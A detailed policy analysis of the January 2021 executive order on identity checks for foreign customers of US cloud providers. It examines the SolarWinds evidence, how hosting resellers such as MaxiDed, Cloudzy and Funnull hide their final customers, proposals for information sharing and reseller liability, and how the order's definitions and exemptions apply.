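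Nakasone described two gaps: no part of the government could see everything foreign hackers did inside the country, and companies faced legal barriers and disincentives to telling the government about intrusions. The possible remedies Nakasone mentioned included closer partnership with industry and laws about companies "understanding who their customers are". Such laws sound a lot like Trump's order, but Nakasone raised them only as a possibility and did not elaborate.

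Nakasone did not ask for the power to spy inside the United States. When Senator Angus King spoke of a gap in what Cyber Command and the NSA could do, Nakasone replied that the nation needed to see what was going on, but that this was not necessarily a job for either organization. The Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, limited what they could do, and Nakasone wanted to keep the balance between privacy and security. On 14 April, he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he was not seeking new legal authority for either organization.

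The claim that hackers abandon servers before investigators can get a warrant fits some hacks better than it fits SolarWinds. The SolarWinds hackers did rotate their addresses, which would have made them harder to follow. But the tainted updates circulated from March 2020, and nobody recognized them until December. Slow legal process could not have been the obstacle for most of that time, because nobody knew there was anything to seek a warrant for. Requiring Amazon to check passports would not have alerted the government either. Customer records become useful once somebody has a suspicious address to ask about, and in this case that lead came from a private company, nine months after the updates began circulating.

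### O'Brien's claim about "every cyber incident"

Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security advisor, went much further than the order in a White House statement on 19 January 2021. He said that abuse of American IaaS had "played a role in every cyber incident during the last four years", including those at FireEye and SolarWinds. The statement gave no evidence for this.

The claim is false if taken literally, because "every cyber incident" would include an employee who copies files onto a memory stick. It isn't true even of every large foreign attack. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then copied itself from machine to machine. It caused billions of dollars in damage worldwide, and the usual public accounts of the attack include no rented American server.

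The weaker claim that most serious foreign intrusions involve a rented American server at some point is plausible. NSTAC observes that most hackers route their activity through at least one intermediary, and American companies rent out a large share of the world's servers. But by this standard, an American server would have played "a role" in an intrusion even if the hacker had only kept a copy of some stolen files on it for an afternoon.

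The government also had a good opportunity to support the claim in December 2022, when the White House asked NSTAC to study foreign abuse of American infrastructure. Officials from several agencies briefed the committee. NSTAC said in its working draft that the officials all considered the abuse significant but could not specify which kinds worried them most, what tactics the hackers used, or where the agencies had the greatest difficulty. The committee received no rigorous studies weighing the possible remedies, and concluded that the scale of the problem was "not well understood or documented". O'Brien may have relied on classified evidence, but it is odd that the president's own advisers had received nothing more specific two years later.

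O'Brien was right about SolarWinds. FireEye, CISA and Amazon all confirmed that the hackers used rented servers. The later Exchange attacks were a second strong example. The public evidence shows that Russian and Chinese hackers rented American servers to hide two major espionage campaigns, which came to light within three months of each other. It doesn't show what share of foreign attacks relied on such servers, or how many would have failed without them.

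### The case for sharing information instead

Many of the people closest to SolarWinds thought the main problem was that nobody had put the available information together. Smith told the senators that knowledge of attacks was held in separate "silos" across companies and parts of the government, and that only the attacker knew everything that had happened. He asked Congress to require companies to report intrusions, and admitted that executives don't usually request new laws for their own companies. FireEye had come forward voluntarily, and Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, wondered whether the country would still be unaware of the attack if it hadn't.

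FBI Director Christopher Wray also favored a reporting law, arguing that if one company promptly reported a break-in, the FBI might be able to act before the hackers reached others. He also mentioned changes to the government's subpoena powers, but called them "tweaks". In March 2022, Congress told CISA to write rules requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. By then, Trump's order on customer identity had still not produced a proposed rule.

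Senator Ron Wyden objected to the suggestion that warrants had been an obstacle. He pointed out that the government could already monitor everything on its own networks, "and yet the hacking of nine federal agencies somehow went unnoticed". He wanted the government to fix its own defenses before it considered powers that might threaten privacy. His argument is strong for the nine agencies but weaker for the many private victims, whose networks the government has no general right to monitor.

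NSTAC made the fullest case for sharing. It illustrated the problem with the example of a hacker who emails malicious software to an American victim, and described what each company along the way could see.

| Company | What it may see |
|---|---|
| Hosting provider | The hacker's billing details, where the hacker logged in from, other servers on the same account, and the victim's address |
| Domain name registrar | The contact and payment details given for the domain |
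| Victim's internet provider | That the victim's computer sent about a gigabyte to a certain address at a certain time |
| Victim's security company | The malicious software and the addresses it contacted |

No company in this example sees enough to understand the whole attack, and some pieces look innocent on their own. A gigabyte sent to a cloud provider could be a routine backup. If the security company tells the hosting provider which address the malicious software contacted, the provider can find the account, shut it down and look for other servers the same customer rented.

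NSTAC found that companies hold back information partly because they fear lawsuits, breaches of privacy law and damage to their reputations. These fears also give companies, especially small and mid-sized ones, a reason not to find out what is happening on their networks. NSTAC proposed a working group of companies and agencies to exchange information about current attacks, and a trial of technology that would let them analyze data together without exposing personal details. It also recommended updating the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies some legal protection when they share information. Congress let the act expire on 30 September 2025 and revived it temporarily in November.

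NSTAC concluded that the identity checks in Trump's order "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse, and The CyberWire quoted its view that they "would likely do more harm". NSTAC reasoned in part that companies can't quickly tell foreign customers from American ones, and that stricter rules for foreigners give hackers another reason to pose as Americans.

Some of this should be discounted because the committee's members come from the industry that would have to pay for the checks. Its chairman, Scott Charney, was a Microsoft executive. He presided over the September 2023 meeting at which members were due to vote on the draft (NSTAC 2023). The White House had also asked for ideas that kept "a voluntary, private sector-driven operational model", which largely ruled out endorsing a mandatory rule. The committee's complaint about missing evidence is harder to dismiss, because government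 officials had every chance to supply some.

Information sharing also doesn't replace customer records. In the committee's example, the hosting provider shares details that include the hacker's billing information. If that information is false, sharing it faster mostly spreads a false name, though even a false name can be useful if the hacker used it with other providers. Besides addressing customer records, Trump's order told officials to work with cloud companies on voluntary information sharing.

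### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

State hackers still rent servers. In August 2025, American and allied agencies warned that Chinese government hackers who had broken into telephone and internet companies around the world were working from virtual private servers and hijacked routers. The warning did not establish how many of the servers were in the United States, so it is weaker evidence that state hackers rent from American providers in particular.

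More recent information on criminals comes from Spamhaus (2026), an organization that tracks spam and malicious software. Its report on botnet command servers from January to June 2026 singles out providers that were struggling to keep botnet operators off their networks. *Botnet Spotlight*, a Spamhaus article (Arnold, 2026), reports that some legitimate companies with a bad record of hosting such servers had begun to remove them more effectively in the second half of 2025.

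In November 2025 the NSA and agencies from several allied countries published advice on "bulletproof" hosting companies, which knowingly rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. The agencies want internet providers to block these companies' traffic and so "force cybercriminals onto legitimate infrastructure". This could push hackers toward the respectable American servers that Trump wanted to make less attractive to them in 2021, but a legitimate provider will at least answer a subpoena and close an account when it receives good evidence of abuse. If the plan works, more criminals will become customers of companies that keep proper records, so it will matter more whether the names in those records are real.

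## How resellers hide the final customer

A provider can verify a customer's identity correctly and still not know who is using the server, because the customer may be a reseller that rents servers to other people. Trump's 2021 order mentions foreign resellers for this reason, and Russia's foreign intelligence service often rented its servers through them.

### The wholesale trade in servers

Much of the cost of a data center is the same whether its machines are rented or idle, so the owner may prefer to rent fifty servers to one hosting company at a discount rather than look for fifty separate customers. The hosting company finds the customers, advertises in the local language, bills in the local currency and answers the phone when something breaks. Alrwais, Liao and colleagues found in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2017) that these discounts supported many small hosting businesses, most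 run by one person or a few people. Software that handled sign-ups, billing and support for such a business cost $15 a month.

Many resellers offer "white-label" hosting, which means they sell another company's product under their own name. The customer sees the reseller's brand on the website, the invoice and the control panel, and may never learn who owns the machine. The reseller's software can order a server from the provider automatically, so nobody at the provider has to know that the server is for someone else.

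One machine can pass through several sellers. For example, its owner might lease it to a hosting company, which splits it into 20 virtual private servers and sells five of them to a smaller company. That company sells one to a web designer, who uses it for a bakery's website. The internet addresses may come from another company, since some companies lease out blocks of addresses without servers. The company listed in the public registry for an address may therefore neither own the machine nor know who is using it.

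Most cloud reselling is lawful and routine, but hackers can buy from the same resellers as ordinary businesses. Resellers include a web designer who hosts a bakery's site and a contractor who looks after servers for a few dental practices. A hosting company in Nairobi may rent machines in Virginia because its customers sell to Americans.

### An illustrative chain

This example is invented. A company in Dallas owns a data center and rents 50 physical servers to a hosting company in Warsaw for $80 a month each. The Warsaw company splits each machine into 20 virtual servers. It sells some of them, white-label, for $7 a month each to a one-man business in a country that has no legal assistance treaty with the United States. Its owner sells one for $12 to a customer who gives an email address and pays in cryptocurrency. On 3 March, the customer uses it to log in to a hospital's network in Ohio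 with a stolen password.

| Company | What it knows | How American investigators can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Data center in Dallas | The Warsaw company's name, address and bank account, and which physical machine used the internet address | Subpoena for basic records, a warrant for the contents of the disk |
| Reseller in Warsaw | The sub-reseller's name and payments, and which virtual server had the address on 3 March | Treaty request to Poland |
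| Sub-reseller | The customer's email address, cryptocurrency payment and login addresses | His own cooperation, or that of his country's police |

The hospital gives the FBI the IP address and time of the login. The public registry lists the address under the Dallas company, which answers a subpoena completely and accurately within two weeks. The company names its customer, a registered Polish company that has always paid on time.

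An American subpoena may not be enforceable against a company with no presence in the United States, so the Justice Department sends a request to Poland. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime that lets Polish police have the records preserved quickly while the request is processed. The records arrive eight months later, but they identify only the sub-reseller. He doesn't reply to emails from the FBI, and no treaty requires his government to make him, so investigators have no formal way left to identify the customer.

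Investigators have other options. If they act before the customer wipes the virtual server, they can get a warrant and have the Dallas company copy its disk, though the other 19 virtual servers on the machine belong to people with no connection to the case. If the sub-reseller does cooperate, the email account may be with an American company that they can subpoena, and the cryptocurrency payment may lead back to an exchange that checked its customer's passport. But the login addresses may lead only to another rented server, and investigators would then have to start again.

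If a rule had required the Dallas company to verify its foreign customers, it would have asked the Warsaw company for incorporation papers and the names of its owners. The Warsaw company would have passed the check with genuine information, but this would not have helped anyone find the hacker.

### Abuse inside legitimate networks

Criminals once relied more on "bulletproof" hosts that had their own networks. A security company that saw enough attacks coming from one of these networks could easily block all of it. Many such hosts then began renting from ordinary providers, where blocking the network would also cut off thousands of innocent customers.

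To measure the change, Alrwais and colleagues looked up about 30,000 addresses in the public registries, all of which a commercial security service had blacklisted over three days in July 2016. Only 50 belonged to networks with a reputation bad enough to count as bulletproof. But 80.3% of the addresses were in sub-allocations, which are smaller blocks that a provider carves out of its own range, often for a particular customer.

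That figure overstates the role of resellers. The provider's clients owned and managed only 43% of the sub-allocations, and some of those clients were presumably ordinary businesses that had been hacked. A smaller sample, drawn from Spamhaus's list of address blocks it believed criminals controlled, is better evidence. The researchers matched 95 entries on the list to 164 registered blocks. All 164 were inside legitimate providers' networks, and the providers' clients ran 73.7% of them.

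The researchers also tested how hard it was to become a reseller. They applied to two providers, ColoCrossing and Voxility, using a false name and address and a working phone number. One provider confirmed the number by text message, and the other required a phone call, which was mostly a sales pitch. Within days the researchers had a server in the United States for $79 a month and another in Europe for $215, each with its own block of IP addresses. ColoCrossing also entered the fictitious business in the public registry. Neither provider asked for anything that a criminal would have struggled to supply, though two applications can't show what the whole industry did in 2016 or what it does now.

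The team then trained software to recognize malicious sub-allocations, using signs such as how quickly websites moved in and out of a block. In tests it found 98% of the known bad blocks, and 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were legitimate. In nine months of registry data, a conservative version of the software flagged about 39,000 blocks across 3,200 networks. The method works only if providers record in the registry which customer has which block, and the researchers' first look at the data suggested that many of the abused providers did.

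### MaxiDed's records

Two years later, a police seizure let researchers check that assumption against a hosting seller's own records. In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a seller registered in Dominica, and arrested two men alleged to be its owner and its administrator. Dutch investigators rebuilt its customer database from the seized servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) used the database to study seven years of the company's business.

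MaxiDed, which owned no network, ran a web shop where 14 outside merchants listed servers belonging to legitimate hosting companies. It took 20% of each sale. Many listings included the kinds of abuse the buyer was allowed, from pirated films to forging the source address of internet traffic. Administrators also offered servers for controlling botnets, but preferred to discuss those in private chat. The merchant rented the matching server from the legitimate company only after the customer had paid MaxiDed, then passed it on to the customer, who did not know the merchant existed.

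When a legitimate company shut a server down after complaints, the customer lost the remaining rental days but could buy another server. Customers planning riskier activity rented for shorter periods, so they had less to lose. In one exchange, an administrator offered to switch a suspended server back on for a $300 "abuse fee".

The merchants offered 56,113 different server packages over the seven years, and 14,931 of them openly allowed abuse. Buyers bought only about a fifth of those. The servers came from 394 legitimate providers. Fifteen of them supplied half of the abuse-friendly servers sold, but the researchers doubted that pressuring those fifteen would have achieved much, since the merchants could turn to hundreds of others.

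As far as Noroozian and colleagues could tell, most of the merchants had no reseller agreement with the companies they rented from. They copied offers from those companies' public sales pages and bought as ordinary retail customers. This is a problem for any rule that gives resellers special duties, because the provider would have had no reason to think it was dealing with one. The researchers also checked the public registry for ten servers at each of 22 reputable providers. The registry showed that the provider had assigned the address to somebody else in only 24% of cases, and none of the entries led to MaxiDed. The 2017 detection method would probably have missed most of these servers.

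MaxiDed itself could connect a server's address to an order, a payment and whatever contact details the customer had typed in. An investigator would have wanted this information, but it was held in the middle of the chain, and police got it only by seizing the company's machines. The researchers chose not to examine customers' personal details, so their study doesn't show how many of the names were real.

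MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years and kept just over $280,000 of it, before paying for staff or offices. A typical virtual server that allowed abuse cost $35 a month, against $25 for one that didn't. The researchers thought that with margins this thin, even a small rise in costs could make such a business unsustainable. Identity checks might cause such a rise, because the two merchants with the most suppliers used 134 and 276 providers and would have to get around a check at each one. But the owners also made over $4 million from a file-sharing site that they ran on servers rented through MaxiDed, so they might have accepted losses on the hosting.

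### Cloudzy

On 1 August 2023, the Texas security company Halcyon accused the server seller Cloudzy of supplying ransomware gangs and government hackers. Its investigation had started with two criminals who broke into companies and locked their files for ransom. Their servers had internet addresses from several providers, but some of the machines had distinctive names. Halcyon bought servers to compare, and only those from Cloudzy had the same names. It then searched for the names elsewhere and linked them to attacks by other groups.

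*Cloud company assisted 17 different government hacking groups, US researchers say*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reported that the groups came from seven countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. One of the Russian groups was Nobelium, Microsoft's name for the SolarWinds hackers. CrowdStrike told Reuters that it had seen criminals, but no state-sponsored hackers, using Cloudzy.

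According to The Record's *Iranian cloud company accused of hosting cybercriminals, nation-state hackers*, researchers needed only an email address and cryptocurrency to buy a server from Cloudzy. Much of the malicious activity ran on capacity that Cloudzy had rented from 12 other companies, including the large European hosts OVH and Leaseweb. When the researchers complained to Cloudzy about ransomware, it eventually told them to contact the companies that had registered the IP addresses. Those companies would normally forward such a complaint back to Cloudzy, their customer.

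Halcyon and Cloudzy disagree widely on how much of Cloudzy's business was malicious. Halcyon, whose analysis covered 90 days according to SecurityWeek, put it at 40% to 60%. Hannan Nozari, Cloudzy's chief executive, put it at 2% and compared his company to a knife factory. Nozari was counting clients, while Halcyon was counting servers or activity. One bad client can rent many servers, so this could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

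In a statement last updated in December 2024, Cloudzy (2023) called the accusation false. It said that more than 48,000 developers and companies used its network, that it closed abusive accounts and cooperated with the police, and that every cloud has the same problem. It also complained that the researchers had withheld their evidence and never sent it a usable abuse report. The last complaint seems inconsistent with The Record's account of the exchange over ransomware. The researchers had published lists of addresses and a description of their method, though not enough for an outsider to reproduce the estimate of 40% to 60%.

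Cloudzy's nationality was also in dispute. It had registered in Wyoming, and Nozari told Reuters that it needed an American base to register internet addresses there. The researchers concluded that it almost certainly operated from Tehran, which could put it in breach of US sanctions. Nozari said he lived outside Iran but admitted that employees of an Iranian hosting company helped with the work. A provider that checked only foreign customers might have treated Cloudzy as American and not checked it, unless it also asked who owned the company and where they were.

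According to Halcyon's *Cloudzy Command and Control Provider Report* (2023), one of the upstream companies, IPXO, contacted the researchers soon after publication. IPXO leases out internet addresses, and it confirmed that Cloudzy was leasing 14 ranges from it and reselling them. It asked for more information and took steps against further abuse. IPXO knew Cloudzy was its customer but needed outsiders to tell it what Cloudzy's customers were doing.

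### Funnull

Cloudzy's suppliers were mostly mid-sized hosting companies, but criminals have also hidden among the addresses of the largest cloud providers. Intel 471 (2021) described a criminal hosting service that operated among addresses at Google Cloud and Alibaba between 2018 and 2020. The best-known recent case is Funnull, a company based in the Philippines.

Funnull presented itself as a content delivery network, a business that keeps copies of websites on servers close to their visitors. Many of the sites it served were fake investment platforms. Scammers befriended people online, persuaded them to invest cryptocurrency through these sites and then stole it. In January 2025, the security company Silent Push reported that Funnull had rented more than 1,200 internet addresses from Amazon and almost 200 from Microsoft. Silent Push called the practice "infrastructure laundering".

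The scammer's web address pointed to a name that Funnull controlled, and Funnull pointed that name to whichever rented server was working at the time. When Amazon closed an account, Funnull could send the traffic to another rented server without the scammer changing anything. Amazon had closed many of these accounts. It said it already knew about the activity and that Funnull had used fraud to obtain the accounts.

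On 29 May 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull and its administrator, a Chinese national named Liu Lizhi, under Obama's 2015 order on foreign hacking. The Treasury said that Funnull bought IP addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals, and that it was linked to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI. American victims had reported losses of more than $200 million. The FBI connected Funnull to more than 332,000 domain names.

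The sanctions prohibit American companies from doing business with Funnull, so Amazon must now refuse any application in Funnull's name. That does little if Funnull applies under a false name. Funnull is a better argument for identity checks than the Dallas example, where the first customer was honest about who it was. If Amazon is right about the fraud, the first customer in Funnull's chain gave a false name, and Amazon could have caught that without knowing anything about the scammers further down.

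Such chains have continued despite the sanctions. Censys' *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes bulletproof operators who rely on intermediaries, which lease blocks from large providers and sublet them with fewer restrictions. In 2026, researchers at Augur Security described the layers that Iranian government hackers typically use, according to Briefly's *Iran Readied Cyberattack Capabilities for Response Prior to Epic Fury* (Epic Fury was a US military operation against Iran). The first layer was a hosting company in Tehran, and the second was bulletproof hosts abroad, including one in Moldova.

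### Ways to push verification down the chain

The cheapest way for a provider to get final customers checked is to require by contract that its resellers check their own customers and put the same requirement in their contracts with anyone who resells further. The Department of Commerce asked in 2021 how hard it would be for providers to rewrite their terms in this way. Domain registrars already have contracts with their resellers, so the idea is familiar. But the Dallas company in the example has no contract with the sub-reseller and would have to trust the Warsaw company to enforce the term. If it found a breach, its main remedy would be to drop a customer that rents 50 servers. A dishonest reseller can sign the terms and ignore them, and most of MaxiDed's merchants would never have received them.

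Lawmakers could instead hold the US cloud provider responsible for what happens further down the resale chain, since that company is within reach of American courts and has something to lose. American telephone companies already have to take effective steps to know the companies that send them calls, and Commerce's 2024 proposed rule would have made US cloud providers responsible for their foreign resellers' identity checks.

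The industry's main objection is that the top provider often can't identify the customers it would be responsible for. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, told Commerce that the owner of the equipment may have no reason to hold contact or payment details for a reseller's customers, because only the reseller deals with them. It added that a customer list is one of a reseller's most valuable assets, and that giving it to the supplier would seriously harm the reseller's business. A supplier with its own sales team could use the list to sell to those customers directly.

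The coalition represents companies that would have to pay for the checks, but its description of the market fits the evidence from MaxiDed and Cloudzy. Its objection is weaker against a rule that lets resellers keep the records themselves and produce them only when investigators ask. Such a rule would protect the reseller's business, because the supplier would never see the customer list, but it would leave the records with the company that has the most reason to keep bad ones. If that company is abroad, investigators would again have to wait for a treaty request.

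In *Tickets to Hide*, Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026) studied internal records that investigators had copied from a Dutch host with a poor reputation during a 2020 raid. The company had received 1.3 million abuse reports in nine years. Many involved resellers, one of which excused itself by writing that "we can't control every client". The host ignored most reports from individuals, but it passed on 60% of the spam reports from Spamhaus, which could get all of its addresses blocked, and it responded to a network partner that could have disconnected it. Bijmans and colleagues warn against generalizing from one company, but its staff acted when inaction threatened the business. Liability is meant to have roughly the same effect, though it could also lead cautious providers to refuse small or foreign resellers altogether.

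Some would say that providers should cut off resellers with a bad record. The Dutch host tried this in 2014 with a reseller that had drawn thousands of complaints about hacking. It shut down all of the reseller's servers, told it that it was "offering bulletproof hosting", and took it back after some argument. Another reseller, with more than 18,000 reports against it, never lost its account. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* found that many upstream companies step in only when the law compels them. Its example, the German company aurologic, took over the network of Combahton, one of the 12 companies from which Cloudzy had rented. Even a firm decision by one provider would have deprived MaxiDed's merchants of only one of their 394 sources of servers. Cutting off a reseller works better if all providers do it at once, which requires either a shared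 list or a government order.

A government could also license resellers directly, or at least register them, and forbid providers to sell wholesale to anyone not on the register. The FCC does something close to this with its database of telephone companies. Licensing would give regulators direct power over each seller, including foreign ones that wanted American servers. But the server business is larger than the telephone business and easier to enter. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition counts more than 17,000 American businesses in the census category that best fits hosting, not counting foreign ones. Regulators would also have to check who was behind each registered company. Cloudzy's Wyoming address appeared in the incorporation records of more than 2,000 other companies, and a seller that lost its license could return as a new company registered the same way. A reseller who bought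 servers one at a time at retail prices wouldn't need a license.

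## What the January 2021 order told the Commerce Department to do

Trump signed the order on his last full day in office, according to Reuters' *Trump seeks to curb foreign cyber meddling on last day in office* (2021), so carrying it out fell to the Biden administration. Earlier that month Amazon, Google and Apple had dropped Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, and some people on social media saw the order as retaliation against the big cloud companies. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity chief, called the timing "very strange" in SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers*, but doubted that Parler's removal had prompted the order. Overly and Geller (2020) had described a draft in Politico on 4 December, a month before the dispute over Parler, and TechRadar's *Trump looks to block foreign actors from US cloud computing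 services* reported that the order had been in development for two years.

The December draft would have required cloud providers to collect data from both American and foreign customers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2020). The final order covers only foreign customers, perhaps because IEEPA gives a president no power over purely domestic transactions. The preamble may retain wording from the broader plan, since Trump wrote there that providers must verify "persons obtaining an IaaS account", without the word "foreign".

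### Deadlines for agencies

Trump's order instructed agencies and bound no company. O'Brien (2021) said in a statement that day that it "closes a longstanding, critical, security loophole", but it could not do that by itself. The law firm Baker McKenzie told clients to expect no immediate regulatory change and calculated the agencies' deadlines.

| Deadline | Who had to act | Task |
|---|---|---|
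| 19 May 2021 (120 days) | The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security | Ask the industry how to improve information sharing |
| 18 July 2021 (180 days) | The secretary of commerce | Propose rules on identity checks (section 1) and on special measures, which are bans or conditions on accounts linked to a named foreign country or person (section 2) |
| 16 September 2021 (240 days) | The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security | Send the president a report on information sharing (section 3) |

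The order gave Commerce six months to write a proposal, which the public would then comment on, and Commerce missed the July deadline. Route Fifty's *Trump’s last-day order clamps down on foreign access to US-based IaaS* (2021) mistakenly described the six months as a comment period.

### The records providers would keep

Section 1 applies to foreign customers who open an account and to those who already have one, so providers would have had to verify the identities of existing customers too. Trump let Commerce decide which documents to accept and how providers should check them. He was more specific about records, setting a minimum list that Commerce could add to.

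| Record | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Name, national identification number and address | Ask the customer's government whether the person exists, and distinguish people with the same name |
| Means and source of payment, including the bank, card or account number, transaction identifiers and any cryptocurrency wallet address | Ask the bank who owns the account, or follow the wallet's payments to an exchange that knows its customer |
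| Email address and telephone number | Ask the email or telephone company for its own records, and look for the same details at other providers |
| Internet addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each access | Trace the connection back toward the hacker, and compare the times with those of an attack |

Much of this list resembles what investigators can already subpoena under the 1986 disclosure law. The order and the law both use the phrase "means and source of payment". The main addition is the national identification number.

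Even if the name is false, the other records may help. A hacker with a stolen passport still has to pay for the server and log in to it. If someone rents eight servers under eight names but pays for them all from one wallet, an investigator can link the servers. Stolen cards and chains of rented servers make these records less useful, but the hacker has to keep up the deception for as long as the account is open, not just during the passport check.

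Trump wanted the login records for "ongoing verification" that the account still belonged to the same customer. If an account that was always used from Munich is suddenly used from another continent, the customer may have sold it or lost it to a hacker. A check at sign-up can't catch that. Hackers can also take over American customers' accounts, but the order's list does not cover those.

The order is vaguer than the rule for banks. It sets no period for keeping the records and no standard for how sure a provider must be of a customer's identity. It also doesn't mention beneficial owners, so a provider could have recorded everything on the list about a shell company without learning who was behind it. The order doesn't use the banks' vocabulary, but the Department of Commerce (2024) later described the section 1 program as "know-your-customer" or a customer identification program.

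### Limits and exemptions

Trump told Commerce to avoid placing an "undue burden" on providers and to consider the kinds of account they offer, how customers open them and what identifying information is available. This gave Commerce a reason to treat a ten-dollar virtual server differently from a large corporate contract, though the order doesn't include instructions for doing so.

The rules also had to limit third parties' access to the records, except where the law allows it. This would presumably keep out a data broker but not an investigator with a subpoena. Baker McKenzie pointed out that the order did not address customers' privacy rights, or the extra liability that companies might take on by storing sensitive data such as financial account details. That is a reasonable complaint about a rule meant to improve security, because a provider that collects passport numbers gives hackers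 more to steal.

The exemption could have mattered more than either of these limits. After consulting the defense secretary, the attorney general, the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence, Commerce could exempt any provider, type of account or customer from the rules, for example if a provider followed "security best practices" that deterred abuse in other ways. In a letter to Congress that the White House (2021) released the same day, Trump explained this exemption but did not list the records.

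The order doesn't define best practices. NSTAC, the industry committee, described some that providers already used, none of which requires a passport. A provider may refuse a sign-up if the mailing address doesn't match the location of the IP address or telephone number. It may give new customers only a little capacity until they have earned some trust, or block the channel that spammers use to send mail unless a customer asks for it. The committee wanted the government and industry to agree on a list of such practices before Commerce required providers to collect any identity data. Commerce could then use the list as the basis for exemptions.

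Commerce did not have to exempt any provider, but a generous exemption could have let large providers such as Amazon and Microsoft monitor what their customers did instead of checking who they were. Smaller providers might still have had to check identities, since the committee found that they often lack the money and expertise for such monitoring.

### Who counts as a provider and who is foreign

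The duties in section 1 fall on US providers, which section 5 defines as US persons who offer IaaS. The definition therefore covers a US person who only resells someone else's servers. US persons are American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Everyone else is a foreign person.

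The definition of IaaS covers free trials as well as paid servers, so a hacker could not have avoided the checks by moving from one free trial to the next. The law firm Wiley, in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services*, thought the definition might even cover cloud-based email, messaging and some social media. That reading is hard to reconcile with the requirement that customers be able to run their own software, but Wiley was right that nobody would know the definition's limits until Commerce wrote the rules.

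The order defines an account as a formal business relationship for providing IaaS "in which details of such transactions are recorded". Under a literal reading, a provider that records nothing has no accounts and so no customers to verify. Commerce would probably have closed that gap, because otherwise the providers with the worst records would have been exempt.

Suppose a student in Berlin signs up for a free trial with a company in Ohio to run a program for a university course. The student is a foreign person and the trial is an IaaS product, so under the order the company would have to verify the student's identity and keep the listed records, including a national identification number. Commerce could exempt small trials as a type of account. If the student signed up during a semester in Boston, the company wouldn't have to check, because the order treats anyone located in the United States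 as a US person. The order doesn't explain what should happen when the student goes home and keeps using the account.

The answer could also depend on which company the student signs up with. Large American cloud companies often contract with European customers through subsidiaries in countries such as Ireland or Luxembourg. A branch is part of the same legal company as its head office, but a subsidiary is a separate company, here formed under foreign law. The order names branches but not subsidiaries, so an Irish subsidiary doesn't seem to be a US provider, even if its American parent owns the servers. If Commerce had kept to the literal text, many European customers might have fallen outside the rule.

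The same distinction affects customers. Suppose an Ohio manufacturer's Mexican subsidiary rents servers from a provider in Texas. The subsidiary is a foreign person, so the provider would have to verify it. If the Mexican office were only a branch, or if the parent company opened the account in its own name, the customer would be American and the provider would not have to check. If a hacker in Moscow registered a company in Wyoming and rented servers in its name, the official customer would also be American. Cloudzy's Wyoming registration could have had the same effect.

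### What the order says about resellers

In the order's preamble, Trump blamed foreign resellers for making it easier for hackers to get American servers and avoid detection. A comment by the law firm Freshfields, *Does the IaaS order represent the emergence of anti cloud laundering law*, identified the same problem a day later. But the order does little to make resellers check their customers' identities.

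Suppose a company in Singapore rents 100 virtual servers from a provider in Virginia and sells one to a customer in Jakarta. The Virginia provider would have to verify the Singapore company's identity, because the company is a foreign person with an account. It is much less clear whether anyone would have to verify the Jakarta customer's identity.

Section 1 required Commerce to set out the documents and procedures for verifying "any foreign person acting as a lessee or sub-lessee". A sub-lessee rents from someone who is already renting, which fits the customer in Jakarta well. But the list of records applies to a foreign person who "obtains an Account", which more naturally means the Singapore company. The order also defines a "Reseller Account" as an account whose holder will offer the servers to others, but it uses the term only in section 2, on special measures, and not in the section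 on identity checks.

Commerce could have read "sub-lessee" broadly and made the Virginia provider responsible for getting the Jakarta customer verified, perhaps through its contract with the Singapore company. It could also have read the section narrowly and required verification of only the first buyer. On either reading, the Singapore company had no duty to verify anybody, because section 1 puts duties only on US providers. A reseller in Seattle would be a US provider and would have to verify the Jakarta customer itself.

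This left a large gap in the coverage of foreign resellers' customers. Several people who briefed NSTAC in 2023 said the identity requirements then under discussion did not clearly cover them. The first direct demand that foreign resellers verify their customers came in Biden's October 2023 AI order and the Commerce Department's draft regulation that followed, the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*.

### The report on information sharing

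Section 3 mainly assigned work to the Justice and Homeland Security departments. After consulting the industry, they were to send the president a report recommending ways for cloud providers to share more information voluntarily, with one another and with the government. They were also to look for gaps in existing law and consider whether companies needed more protection from lawsuits. The report was to describe how foreign hackers used American servers and to what extent people in the United States were "compromised or unwittingly involved".

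There appears to be no public copy of this report or public notice that the departments delivered it. They had to send it to the president but did not have to publish it, so they may have delivered it privately.

The later record gives little sign of a finished report. On 25 October 2021, more than five weeks after the deadline, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), a business lobby unrelated to the department, complained that section 3 overlapped with Biden's May order on cybersecurity. The Chamber described section 3 as work in progress and did not mention any report. Biden's order also told agencies to remove barriers to sharing threat information, and it may have overtaken Trump's. In December 2022, the White House asked NSTAC to study much of the same subject, and the committee's draft findings do not cite an earlier report from the two departments. If they did write one, it seems to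 have had little influence on those who next studied the question.

### Reactions in January 2021

Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, made one of the better arguments for the order on Twitter. He said that the SolarWinds hackers had used only American cloud servers, to make it hard for US intelligence agencies to track them. The public evidence shows that they relied heavily on such servers, but not that they used nothing else. Identity requirements could push hackers like these onto servers abroad, where the government could follow them more easily. The checks could do this without catching anyone with a false passport, as long as they were enough of a nuisance that hackers rented elsewhere.

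NSTAC noted that the National Security Agency might prefer hackers to use foreign servers, where it has more freedom to collect intelligence, while the FBI might prefer them to stay on American ones, where it can monitor and disrupt them. Alperovitch conceded that smaller providers could find the requirements expensive and lose foreign customers.

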